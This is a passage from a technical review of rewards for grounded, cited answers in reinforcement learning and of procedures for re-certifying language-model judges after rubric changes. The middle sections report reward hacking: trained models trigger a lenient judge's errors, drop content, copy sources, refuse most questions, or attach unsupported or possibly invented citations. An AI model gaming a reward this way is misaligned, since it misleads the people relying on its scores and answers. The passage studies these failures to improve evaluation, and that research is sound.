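The other indirect test, *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), had a judge grade answers about audio clips as grounded or hallucinated, and added parts to the judge one at a time. Adding a rubric for each question that stated what would count as grounded improved agreement with people most. Human-labeled examples and a clearer prompt also helped, but web search made little difference. The finished judge agreed with people 90.1% of the time (a kappa of 0.80), about 4 percentage points below the rate at which people agreed with one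 another.

Sources may matter more than this suggests, because the judge already had a description of each clip and used web search only for questions about outside facts. None of the rubrics required a citation. The measured gain from the rubrics may also be too high, because Soi and colleagues revised them after looking at disagreements on the same answers they used to measure agreement.

The judges in Hou and colleagues' preference study couldn't open the cited sources, so the study doesn't show how well judges check citations. A direct test would have a judge grade the same answers four times, with and without the sources and with and without the citation requirement. People would label which central claims the sources support. When the judge has the sources, comparing its grades with and without the requirement would show whether the requirement adds anything to reading them. When the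 judge doesn't have the sources, the same comparison would show whether the requirement makes it reward citations that don't support the claims.

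## Training experiments with grounding rewards

The judges tested so far graded answers from models that had not been trained on the judges' scores. In training, GRPO reinforces the higher-scoring answers in a group, including any that the judge scored too highly. Suppose 1 answer in 20 contains something that the judge wrongly rewards. About a third of groups of eight will include at least one such answer (1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup> = 34%). Training on those groups makes the fault more common in later groups.

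*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score with a simple formula:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise mostly averages out over many updates, but bias favors the same features every time. A model can therefore raise its score by producing more of those features, even if its answers get no better.

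### How a rubric's faults grow

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this growth. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected.

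With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because as real improvement slows, more of the newly met criteria will be ones where only the judge's verdict changed between runs. But scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, also got worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450.

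Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria, so a test on ordinary answers would not have revealed how badly it would do as a reward. It passed answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted answers that matched only the general topic, as a judge does when it passes a citation for relevance alone. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, and the model being trained mostly learned to trigger the same ones more often.

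A better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including content such as facts and disclaimers. Training made answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and didn't test whether rebalancing the rubric would help.

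*Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly addresses this problem by leaving a random 30–50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. This raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. For a faithfulness rubric, keeping the support check in at every step would be safer, since any step without it could reward invented claims.

### Five rewards for the same models

By contrast, a reward that only penalizes unsupported claims ignores coverage. Wang and colleagues compared five rewards to measure the effect of this omission. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 4,000 prompts, half with a source document and half ordinary user requests without one. For each model, only the reward differed between runs.

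The rewards combine four quantities:

- ***G*** is 1 if the answer has no unsupported or contradictory sentence, and 0 otherwise.
- ***C*** is the coverage score described earlier, with up to 0.8 for required points and up to 0.2 for optional ones.
- ***F*** is the number of supported sentences.
- ***P*** is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one that the model wrote before training, and 0 otherwise.

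Suppose a question has five required points and two optional ones. A short, safe answer covers one required point in one supported sentence. A fuller answer covers all five in five supported sentences and adds one unsupported sentence. If the judge prefers only the fuller answer to the model's earlier one, the rewards are:

| Reward | Formula | Short, safe answer | Fuller answer, one unsupported sentence |
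|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounding only** | *G* | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| **Grounding plus general signs of detail** | *G* + 0.1 log(1 + *F*) + 0.1*P* | 1.07 | 0.28 |
| **Mix** | 0.5*G* + 0.5*C* | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| **Mix with preference** | 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*P* | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| **Coverage only** | *C* | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The short answer still scores higher under both mixes. The mixes are more lenient than the grounding-only reward, but an answer with an unsupported sentence can at best tie with a fully grounded one, because everything other than *G* adds up to at most 0.5.

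Mixing preference into the grounding reward encourages fuller answers because they can get a higher average reward than short answers even when they are fully grounded less often. Suppose the model's short answers are fully grounded 90% of the time. To get a higher average reward, fuller answers must be fully grounded more than 90% of the time under the grounding-only reward, but only more than 19% of the time under the mixed reward.

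The table shows the results, averaged over four benchmarks and two judges. "Claims" is the average number of factual sentences in an answer.

| | Qwen: fully grounded | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims | DeepSeek: fully grounded | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| **Grounding only** | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
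| **Grounding plus detail** | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| **Mix** | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| **Mix with preference** | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| **Coverage only** | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |

The grounding-only reward nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully grounded answers but cut its coverage by more than a quarter. The coverage-only reward raised coverage but lowered the share of fully grounded answers. Rewarding detail in general made Qwen's answers longer without improving coverage, because the extra sentences often weren't what the question called for.

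For Qwen, the plain mix lost most of the grounding gain that the grounding-only reward produced. But for DeepSeek, the mix came within about a point of the grounding-only reward's grounding score and had nearly three times its coverage.

The averages overstate how much coverage Qwen lost because of the grounding-only reward. About 70% of the loss comes from a single benchmark, which asks for biographies without any source. Coverage there fell from 0.39 to about 0.04 under all five rewards, even the one for coverage alone, so the choice of reward can't be the cause. DeepSeek's coverage fell on all four benchmarks under the grounding-only reward.

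The trade-off is clearer on FACTS Grounding, where every question comes with a document. The grounding-only reward raised Qwen's share of fully grounded answers from 44% to 81%, but coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43 and the number of claims per answer fell from 9.5 to 4.6. An answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error, so if errors were independent, the drop in claims alone would have produced more than half of the gain, raising the share to about 67%.

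By the same rough calculation, about 92% of Qwen's sentences had support before training, 96% after training on grounding alone, and 96–97% after training on a mix of grounding and preference. This suggests that sentences from the mix were at least as reliable as those from grounding alone, and that its answers failed more often because they had three times as many claims.

The grounding-only reward also hurt other abilities. Qwen's win rate on creative-writing prompts fell from 20.8% to 10.8%, and its score on CL-bench, a set of tasks graded by checklist, fell from 12.6% to 9.0%. The reward that combined grounding with preference was the only one that improved both models on every measure except length.

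These results are limited because both models are small, the paper gives no confidence intervals, and the same procedure produced the rubrics for training and testing, which favors the rewards that include coverage. The experiment also rewarded answers for being supported but didn't require them to cite sources. For half of the training prompts, the judge had no document and relied on its background knowledge.

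### Copying, silence and a strict reward that avoided both

Besides saying less, a model can exploit a reward for support by copying from its sources. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded the share of sentences that the passages supported. A sentence copied from a passage almost always passes this check. In one set of answers labeled by people, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of those the models wrote themselves.

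They then tried two common defenses. One penalized the model for moving too far from its original behavior, and the other penalized copying. The results on one of the datasets were:

| | Sentences supported | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% |
| **Reward for support** | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% |
| **With a penalty for drifting** | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% |
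| **With a penalty for copying** | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% |

Every version raised the share of supported sentences but got worse at including the expected answers. The penalty for copying led the model to refuse most questions.

Pham and colleagues had more success with a method that rewards a sentence only if the passages support it, the model didn't copy it, and it says more than the question did. The training update also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median result was a 38% lower error rate in the sentences the models wrote themselves and 46% more supported ones. Judges who compared whole answers rated them about as good as the original model's, so the method avoided the usual damage but didn't improve answers overall. The method may also be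 too strict where exact wording matters, as in a question about a contract clause.

A strict reward doesn't always make a model say less. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 if nothing in its answer contradicted documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. The rate of incorrect claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%. Training with a partial-credit reward based on VeriScore, the claim-checking program described earlier, lowered that score by 22.8%.

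The two strict rewards forbid different things, which helps explain the apparent conflict with the results from Wang and colleagues. An answer fails the reward used by Chen and colleagues only if a document contradicts it, so a true detail that the search missed is not penalized, and the model has less reason to leave details out. Chen and colleagues also penalized drift from the original model and stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which limited the damage.

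The drawback is a weaker standard of faithfulness. On the bus-lane question, the reward would penalize an answer with the false 25% figure but not one whose only fault was the invented claim about accidents, because the source doesn't mention accidents.

### Rewarding citations directly

The early systems WebGPT and GopherCite learned from human ratings of cited answers. Newer experiments train models on a judge's score for the citations instead.

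Rewarding only correct answers doesn't seem to teach a model to cite well. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way with their original models on four datasets. Citation faithfulness showed a statistically significant change in only one of the 12 comparisons, where it got worse. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical system, this kind of reward improved correctness but lowered the rating for factual support. Adding a reward for faithfulness raised that rating from 2.82 to 4.55 with little effect on correctness.

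Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, built citations into the reward for search agents. Their questions have a known answer that takes several steps to find. A model splits each question into single facts, which form the rubric. A fact counts only if the agent's final response names the people, places or things involved, the cited pages support the fact, and a chain of other supported facts links it to the final answer. The judge reads at most 20 cited pages, so an agent can't score higher by citing hundreds. The reward is

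reward = (1 − α) × *O* + α × *O* × *R*

where *O* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, *R* is the agent's rubric score divided by the best score in its group, and α is the rubric's weight. With α at 0.3, a wrong answer earns nothing. A correct one earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for its evidence.

The paper reports how accurately a 4-billion-parameter model answered four sets of search questions after training with different versions of the reward. The averages are:

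| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Correct answer only (α = 0)** | 28.7% |
| **α = 0.1** | 30.8% |
| **α = 0.3** | 36.6% |
| **α = 0.5** | 32.4% |
| **α = 0.3, without the chain to the final answer** | 31.9% |
| **α = 0.3, with rubric credit for wrong answers too** | 27.1% |

Without the chain requirement, agents learned to find and cite facts that matched parts of the question but were unrelated to their answer. Giving rubric credit to wrong answers was worse than having no rubric, because early in training, when few answers were correct, it reinforced wrong answers that had good citations.

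Setting α to 0 removes the whole rubric, so the 8-point gain can't be attributed to citations alone. In a separate comparison using a 30-billion-parameter model, the questions broke down into about ten facts each. Cited pages supported 6.2 of these facts before this training, 5.3 after training on correct answers alone and 6.6 after training with the citation rubric.

*MCite-RL* (2026) isolates the effect better. This system answers questions from text and images and marks the visual evidence it used. Removing the rewards for visual citations cut citation precision from 36% to 21% and accuracy from 60% to 54%.

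The results for long research reports are less encouraging. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model mainly on rubrics about content, with a separate citation reward:

citation reward = 0.6 × (average score per claim) + 0.4 × (share of citations that point to a retrieved source)

Each claim's score combines support (1, 0.5 or 0) with relevance (1 or 0), and is zero if either is zero. A claim that needs a citation but has none also scores zero. By this formula, the bus-lane answers would earn:

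| Answer | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| **A:** false claims, no citation | 0 |
| **B:** correct figures, with the source | 1 |
| **C:** Answer A with the source attached | 0.4 |
| **D:** "I cannot tell" | 0.6, if the judge treats it as a claim that needs no citation |

Answer C earns a higher reward than Answer A because it cites a real source, even though the citation supports nothing. The citation reward alone would therefore encourage a model to attach sources to false claims, though admitting ignorance would earn a higher reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses the same formula, instructs its judge to give half credit for support when a small part of a claim contradicts the source.

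To test the citation reward, Shao and colleagues split a training run in two at step 650 and removed the reward from one branch. By step 1,300, the branch with the reward averaged 60.6 on four benchmarks and the branch without it averaged 61.2. On the science benchmark, whose score includes citation quality, they scored 86.4 and 86.7, respectively.

Both branches had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so this result doesn't show that the reward was useless. In the main run, the researchers turned the reward off after step 650 and back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped, which suggests that the reward's effect can wear off. Over the whole run, citation precision on the science benchmark rose from 65% to 91%, but the experiment can't separate the citation reward's contribution from that of the content rubrics.

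Rewarding citations without checking them is riskier. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model trained with such a reward produced about ten times as many strings that looked like citations (0.61 per answer, up from 0.06). All 12 case names found in one set of answers passed a format check. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, which suggests a memorized pattern. Some of the others may be shortened names of real cases, so the paper doesn't call them all invented. The result fits the earlier prediction that a model will cite more if a rubric rewards unchecked citations, but it doesn't show how many were fabricated.

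### Should faithfulness be a condition or a weight?

Some developers make faithfulness a strict condition because a single invented fact, such as a made-up drug dose, can do serious harm to a reader who acts on it, however good the rest of the answer is. If other qualities can make up for an invented fact, a model may also learn to include one occasionally to give a fuller answer.

Others give faithfulness a weight because models can learn to say little under strict conditions, as both models trained on grounding alone did. Omissions can do harm, for instance if a medical answer leaves out a warning. Models also learn little from a strict reward when most answers fail, as the earlier comparison of gates and sums showed.

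The two positions are closer than they seem, because the mixes that Wang and colleagues tested never rank a flawed answer above a fully grounded one. The main difference from a strict reward is that these mixes still score better flawed answers above worse ones. The success of Chen and colleagues also suggests that what a reward forbids matters as much as how strict it is. None of these experiments applied the strict condition only to central claims. Doing so might keep most of the protection while giving models less reason to drop useful details.

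A strict condition suits drug doses, court filings and summaries of contracts, where errors have serious consequences, readers may not check the sources, and "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. It works best if the rubric separately requires the important points and most of the questions can be answered from the sources. A weight suits literature surveys, background research and early drafts, where readers expect to follow the links and a missing topic may be a bigger problem for them than a doubtful detail. A weight also suits training a model that rarely produces a fully supported answer.

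A developer can also combine the two by training with a weighted reward and then applying a strict check before showing an answer to the user. The model would still learn from partly good answers, and the user would not see answers that failed the check. None of these studies tested this combination, and it would still depend on a judge that catches unsupported claims in the trained model's answers.

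## How to re-certify a judge after a rubric change

After any change to a rubric, nobody has measured the judge's error rates under the new version. To certify the judge, the developer tests it on held-out answers that people have labeled and shows that its errors stay within limits set in advance. How much of this testing the developer has to repeat depends on whether the edit changed only the rubric's wording or also its standard.

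### A new wording or a new standard

Suppose a developer adds the instruction "Quote the passage you relied on" to a rubric that contains the question "Does the source support this claim?" The edit changes what the judge does but not which answers are sound. The old human labels still apply, so the developer only has to check that the judge's sound-pass and flaw-catch rates have not dropped.

Suppose the developer starts to require a citation for every central claim. An answer that correctly reports the fall from 42 to 38 minutes but cites nothing is now flawed, though it was sound under the old rubric. People have to label the answers again, because a judge that follows the new rule would count as wrong under the old labels. The old and new pass rates also measure different things, so a model's score could drop from 60% to 45% even if its answers haven't changed.

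Relabeling takes less work if the original labels recorded separate facts, such as whether the source supports each central claim, whether the answer cites that source, and whether the answer covers the question. Most of those labels will often still apply under a new standard.

Developers can misjudge whether an edit changed the standard or only the wording. Claude Opus changed the standard when it was told to look for ambiguity and gaps. Asgari and colleagues also describe work by Ding and colleagues in which edits that preserved the criteria and passed the usual validation still shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9% in the domains that mattered. One way to check is to have people label a few dozen answers under each wording without seeing the judge's verdicts. If their labels differ more between wordings than when they relabel under the same wording, the standard has probably changed.

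### Criteria that shift during grading

Human graders' standards can change even when nobody edits the rubric. In 2024 work on EvalGen, a tool for aligning automatic checks with human grades, people's criteria shifted as they graded, an effect called criteria drift. A grader might accept "about 10%" in the first bus-lane answer, then start rejecting such figures after reading many loosely rounded ones. The early and late labels would then follow different standards, and no judge could match both.

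Developers can let the graders work through a practice batch, settle the written guidelines, and only then label the certification set from scratch. Mixing a few early answers back in at the end shows whether the graders' standard has shifted again.

Soi and colleagues used human labels to improve the rubrics for MISHAP-Bench, the audio benchmark described earlier. Seven graduate researchers labeled 1,000 responses. The team ran the judge on the same responses, read the cases where it disagreed with the labels, revised the rubrics and measured agreement again.

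The paper illustrates the loop with a solo piano clip and a question about which violin technique the player uses. A rubric that requires an explicit correction would fail the reply "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", although a person might well accept it. The fix is to accept admissions of uncertainty but still fail replies that invent details about a violin. Over three versions of the rubrics, the judge's agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.722 to 0.781 and then 0.797.

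The revision loop is a good way to write a rubric, but it can't certify one, because the developer uses the same responses to revise the rubric and to measure the result. A developer with 1,000 labeled responses could use 600 for the loop and keep 400 for a single final test. Once the developer has edited the rubric to fix errors on those 400, testing the next version requires new responses.

### The procedure

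1. **Freeze both versions.** Save the exact text of the old and new rubrics, along with the judge model, its settings, its search tool and the rule that combines the checks.
2. **Set the error limits.** Decide how low each rate may be and how far it may fall from its old value.
3. **Draw held-out answers.** Include enough sound answers and enough flawed ones to measure each rate separately. If the standard has changed, label them under the new one.
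4. **Grade every answer with both rubrics.** Repeat the grading to measure rerun noise.
5. **Compare the verdicts in pairs.** Count the answers whose verdict changed, in each direction.
6. **Inspect the difficult kinds of answer separately.** These are confident uncited claims, cited but unsupported claims, true uncited claims and admissions of ignorance.
7. **Accept, reject or revise.** A revised rubric goes back to the first step with new held-out answers.
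8. **Record the version.** Store the rubric, the judge, the date and the measured error rates with every score.

Han and Kim took the first two steps unusually seriously in their study of disputed clauses. They committed their hypotheses and tests to version control, then sealed the rubrics, judge settings and sample in a file with a digital fingerprint. They extracted the human labels for the evaluation only after that. They had also decided to count a change in agreement among judges as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero. On one dataset, agreement rose by 0.027 with an interval above zero, which they did not count because the rise was too small.

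The limits should reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. A judge of drug advice needs to catch a high share of flawed answers. A judge that supplies a training reward also needs to pass a decent share of sound answers, or the model being trained may learn to say less.

A random sample of ordinary answers may contain too few flawed ones. If 10% of answers are flawed, a sample of 400 has only about 40, so the developer should add more. This doesn't distort the two rates, because one is measured only on flawed answers and the other only on unflawed answers. Asgari and colleagues recommend at least two labeled examples of each rare flaw in each setting, because their own tests didn't prevent the loss of a useful check when there was only one example.

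The repeats in the fourth step don't enlarge the sample. Grading 200 answers three times still gives evidence about only 200 answers, though taking the majority verdict removes some noise. If the judge searches the live web, the developer should alternate between the old and new rubrics during the run. Otherwise, drift like the searching judge's in Naboulsi's study could be mistaken for an effect of the new wording.

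### Counting answers that are not independent

The comparison in the fifth step can go wrong if several verdicts concern the same answer. Rao and Callison-Burch regraded students' chemistry answers after adding five worked examples to the judge's prompt. Of 819 verdicts, 54 went from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. A test that treats the verdicts as independent would give a *p*-value of about 0.02, but Rao and Callison-Burch chose not to run it because each answer had received several verdicts, and errors on the same answer tend to occur together.

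Khanmohammadi and colleagues asked what share of models' answers to questions about medical images a clinic could accept without review while keeping the error rate below 20%. Five models answered each question. For one confidence measure, the researchers certified 26.9% of answers when they treated the five answers as independent, but only 6.0% when they treated each question as one unit. On new questions, the threshold that assumed independence gave an error rate of 20.9%, above the 20% limit.

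A developer who uses a checklist should therefore compare the verdicts on whole answers. If several answers share a question or source, the developer should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole groups of these answers, as Han and Kim did.

### Four kinds of answer to inspect

The right verdict on each kind depends on the standard. Here is how they look in the bus-lane example:

| Kind of answer | Example | If citations are optional | If citations are required |
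|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident uncited claim** | Answer A's 25% cut | Fail | Fail |
| **Cited but unsupported claim** | Answer C, the same claim with the source attached | Fail | Fail |
| **True uncited claim** | A fall from 42 to 38 minutes, with no source named | Pass | Fail |
| **Admission of ignorance** | Answer D | Pass only if the sources don't settle the question | Pass only if the sources don't settle the question |

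The two standards differ only on true claims that lack a citation. If an edit meant to change only the wording makes the judge fail many answers with such claims, it has probably introduced a citation requirement by accident.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer adds the request for a quoted passage without changing the standard. The flaw-catch rate must be at least 85%, and the sound-pass rate may fall by no more than 5 percentage points. The test set has 200 sound and 200 flawed answers, each to a different question.

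The old rubric caught 150 of the flawed answers and the new one catches 180, so the flaw-catch rate rises from 75% to 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from about 85% to 93%, which just meets the limit. The sound-pass rate falls from 90% to 86%:

| Sound answers | New: pass | New: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old: pass** | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| **Old: fail** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
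| **Total** | 172 | 28 | 200 |

McNemar's test uses only the 20 answers whose verdict changed. If the two rubrics were equally strict, each of these verdicts would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance that 20 tosses split 14 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, is about 0.12. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the change is not significant.

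The developer might conclude that the new rubric is as good as the old one at passing sound answers, but the test doesn't show that. The size of the change and its standard error are

change = (6 − 14) ÷ 200 = −4 points

standard error = √(20 − 8² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 2.2 points

where 20 is the number of changed verdicts and 8 is the difference between the two directions. The 95% interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −8.3 to +0.3 points. The data are compatible with no loss at all, but also with a loss of 8 points. Since the interval extends beyond −5, the new rubric has not met the limit.

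A high *p*-value may only mean that the test was too small. When Asgari and colleagues restricted Opus to deleting or merging checks, the revised SummEdits rubric failed four more of the 51 sound summaries and passed none that had failed before. McNemar's *p* was 0.125, although the pass rate had dropped by 8 points. With thousands of answers, a loss of 1 point can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

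The right test here is non-inferiority, which requires the whole interval to lie above the allowed loss. An equivalence test also sets an upper limit, so it can reject a judge for being better. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, prefer non-inferiority for this reason when testing whether a judge can replace a human annotator.

The developer can't rescue the result by raising the limit to 10 points afterwards, because a limit chosen to fit the data will always be met. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) calculated the bounds for their null results from the data, so they present them as the effects they could rule out and don't claim equivalence.

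A larger test might settle the matter, depending on the true loss. If the rubrics are equally strict on average and 10% of verdicts still change, a test with 200 sound answers has about a 60% chance of meeting the 5-point limit. With about 310, the chance is 80%. But if the true loss is 4 points, the test would need roughly 3,800 sound answers for a 50% chance of showing that the loss is below 5. Revising the rubric would probably take less work.

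The separate inspection shows what to revise. Suppose the flawed answers break down as follows:

| Kind of flawed answer | Number | Old rubric caught | New rubric caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident uncited claims** | 100 | 62 | 98 |
| **Cited but unsupported claims** | 80 | 72 | 64 |
| **Needless admissions of ignorance** | 20 | 16 | 18 |

The totals are still 150 and 180, but the judge has become worse at catching bad citations. Perhaps it now quotes a passage on the right topic and treats that as support. Suppose also that 12 of the 14 sound answers it newly fails make true claims without a citation. The developer could then add an example of a relevant passage that doesn't support a claim, state that citations are optional, and test the revision on new answers.

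### Comparing the judge with human annotators

The paired test compares two rubrics, but a judge could do badly with both. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether using the judge is at least as good as hiring another annotator. Their test needs at least three people and 50–100 labeled examples:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each answer, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the judge and how many agree with the person set aside.
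2. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more, and test whether the judge's share is significantly larger than what remains.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

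Suppose the judge does at least as well as the first annotator on 88 of 100 answers, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge's 88% has to be significantly above 75%, and it is (*p* ≈ 0.007 before the correction). With three annotators, the judge has to win at least two such comparisons.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The procedure requires the same people to label every answer, which is often impractical when checking a long document takes an hour. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement with a test that repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each answer, replaces one label with the judge's, and measures how much agreement within the panel changes.

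By default, their test lets disagreement grow by at most 10%. If the human panel has a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, its disagreement is 0.30, so the allowed loss is 0.03 (before an adjustment for panel size). Agreement with the judge on the panel must then be reliably above 0.67. About 100 items are often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and even with their best prompting methods, the judges passed in 95 of 201 combinations.

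These tests usefully supplement the error limits but can't replace them. A judge might pass under both the old and new rubrics and still make more of the mistakes that matter most under the new one. Like raw agreement, the tests can favor a judge that passes every answer when nearly all of them are sound, although Calderon and colleagues suggest a modification for unbalanced labels.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

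Even a certified judge usually gives a biased pass rate, because the number of sound answers it fails rarely equals the number of flawed answers it passes. The rates of these two errors can be used to correct the bias.

Let *θ* be the share of a model's answers that are really sound, *s* the judge's sound-pass rate and *c* its flaw-catch rate. The judge passes a share *s* of the sound answers and wrongly passes a share 1 − *c* of the flawed ones. Its raw pass rate *r* is therefore

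*r* = *s* × *θ* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *θ*) = (1 − *c*) + (*s* + *c* − 1) × *θ*

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*r* + *c* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

The denominator is Youden's *J*. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests.

In the worked example, the old rubric has *s* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.75. If a model's raw pass rate under it is 60%, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 54%. The new rubric has *s* = 0.86 and *c* = 0.90, so the same model's raw pass rate would be 0.86 × 0.54 + 0.10 × 0.46, or about 51%. A developer who compared only the raw rates would think the model had become 9 points worse.

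A rubric change can make a real improvement look like a decline. If the model's true rate rose from 54% to 60% while the developer switched rubrics, the reported rate would fall from 60% to 56%.

The corrected rate is uncertain because the error rates come from a limited number of labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If the 60% came from 1,000 answers, the formula puts the true rate between about 47% and 61%. Grading an unlimited number of answers would still leave an interval about 11 points wide, because only more human labels can improve the estimates of *s* and *c*.

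To use those labels efficiently, Lee and colleagues start with about ten sound and ten flawed answers, estimate the judge's error rate on each kind, and then collect more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most. For the old rubric in this example, that is mainly flawed answers.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the labeled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it on GPT-5.4's decisions about whether two review comments were similar. The researchers estimated the error rates from 164 labeled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs. None of the labeled pairs had two human-written comments, so the researchers had to assume that the same rates held for such pairs.

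Comparing two models needs the same caution, because the judge may accept one model's fluent falsehoods more often than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises developers who use the same error rates for several models to justify doing so. Its checklist for reporting also includes both error rates, *J*, whether the scores were corrected, and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can rank the wrong one higher.

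A weak judge makes the correction unstable, because dividing by a small *J* magnifies errors in the estimates. In one test from *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged no defects, so no formula could recover the true rate from its verdicts.

The correction also depends on whose labels count as the truth. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, a model labeled 23.3% of posts as educational. Correcting against the agreed human labels lowered this to 19.5%. Using only the first annotator's labels gave 12.7%, and using only the second's gave 24.0%. Until a developer settles the human standard, the corrected figure will look precise but depend on who did the labeling.

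### Linking old and new scores

Developers often want to compare this month's scores with last year's, which came from a different rubric. The most direct way is to grade one fixed set of answers with both rubrics. Since the answers are identical, any difference beyond the usual variation between reruns comes from the rubric.

The difference for one model doesn't apply to every other model. With the error rates from the worked example, the two rubrics compare as follows:

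| Old rubric reports | Share really sound | New rubric reports | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 23% | 28% | 12 points |
| **60%** | 54% | 51% | 9 points |
| **80%** | 85% | 74% | 6 points |

These points lie on a straight line:

new rate = 1.17 × old rate − 0.19

Subtracting 9 points from every old score would therefore be too harsh on strong models and too lenient on weak ones. The developer can estimate the line directly from a fixed set with answers from several models of different quality, but the line holds only if the judge's error rates are similar for all of those models.

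If the standard has changed too, people need to label the fixed set under both standards. Suppose a citation requirement makes a tenth of the model's answers flawed because they are true but uncited. The true rate falls from 54% to 44%, and if the judge's error rates under the new rubric stay the same, it would report about 43%. Of the 17-point drop from the original 60%, about 9 points come from the change in the judge's error rates and 8 from the stricter standard, with none from a change in the model.

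In this case, the developer should publish the scores as two series and, for a period, grade the same answers with both rubrics. Joining the two series into one line on a chart would suggest that they measure the same thing.

A link between averages can't correct the scores of individual answers. Zhang and Yang kept the rubric the same and had old and new versions of three open models judge research proposals. For two of the models, a straight-line conversion fitted to the scores accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores had changed. The new version of Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could correct both. A training run that rewards individual answers therefore needs new verdicts.

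### Other changes that require a new test

Certification covers a judge and a rubric together, so a new judge model needs a new test even if the rubric stays the same. In Zhang and Yang's study, the new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the spread of the new version's scores but didn't affect the spread of the old version's, so a wording that works for one version may fail with the next.

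Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of proposals before any switch. It asks three questions in order:

| Question | Sign of trouble | Action |
|---|---|---|
| **Can the judge still tell proposals apart?** | More than half the scores are identical, or good and bad proposals score almost the same | Don't use the new judge |
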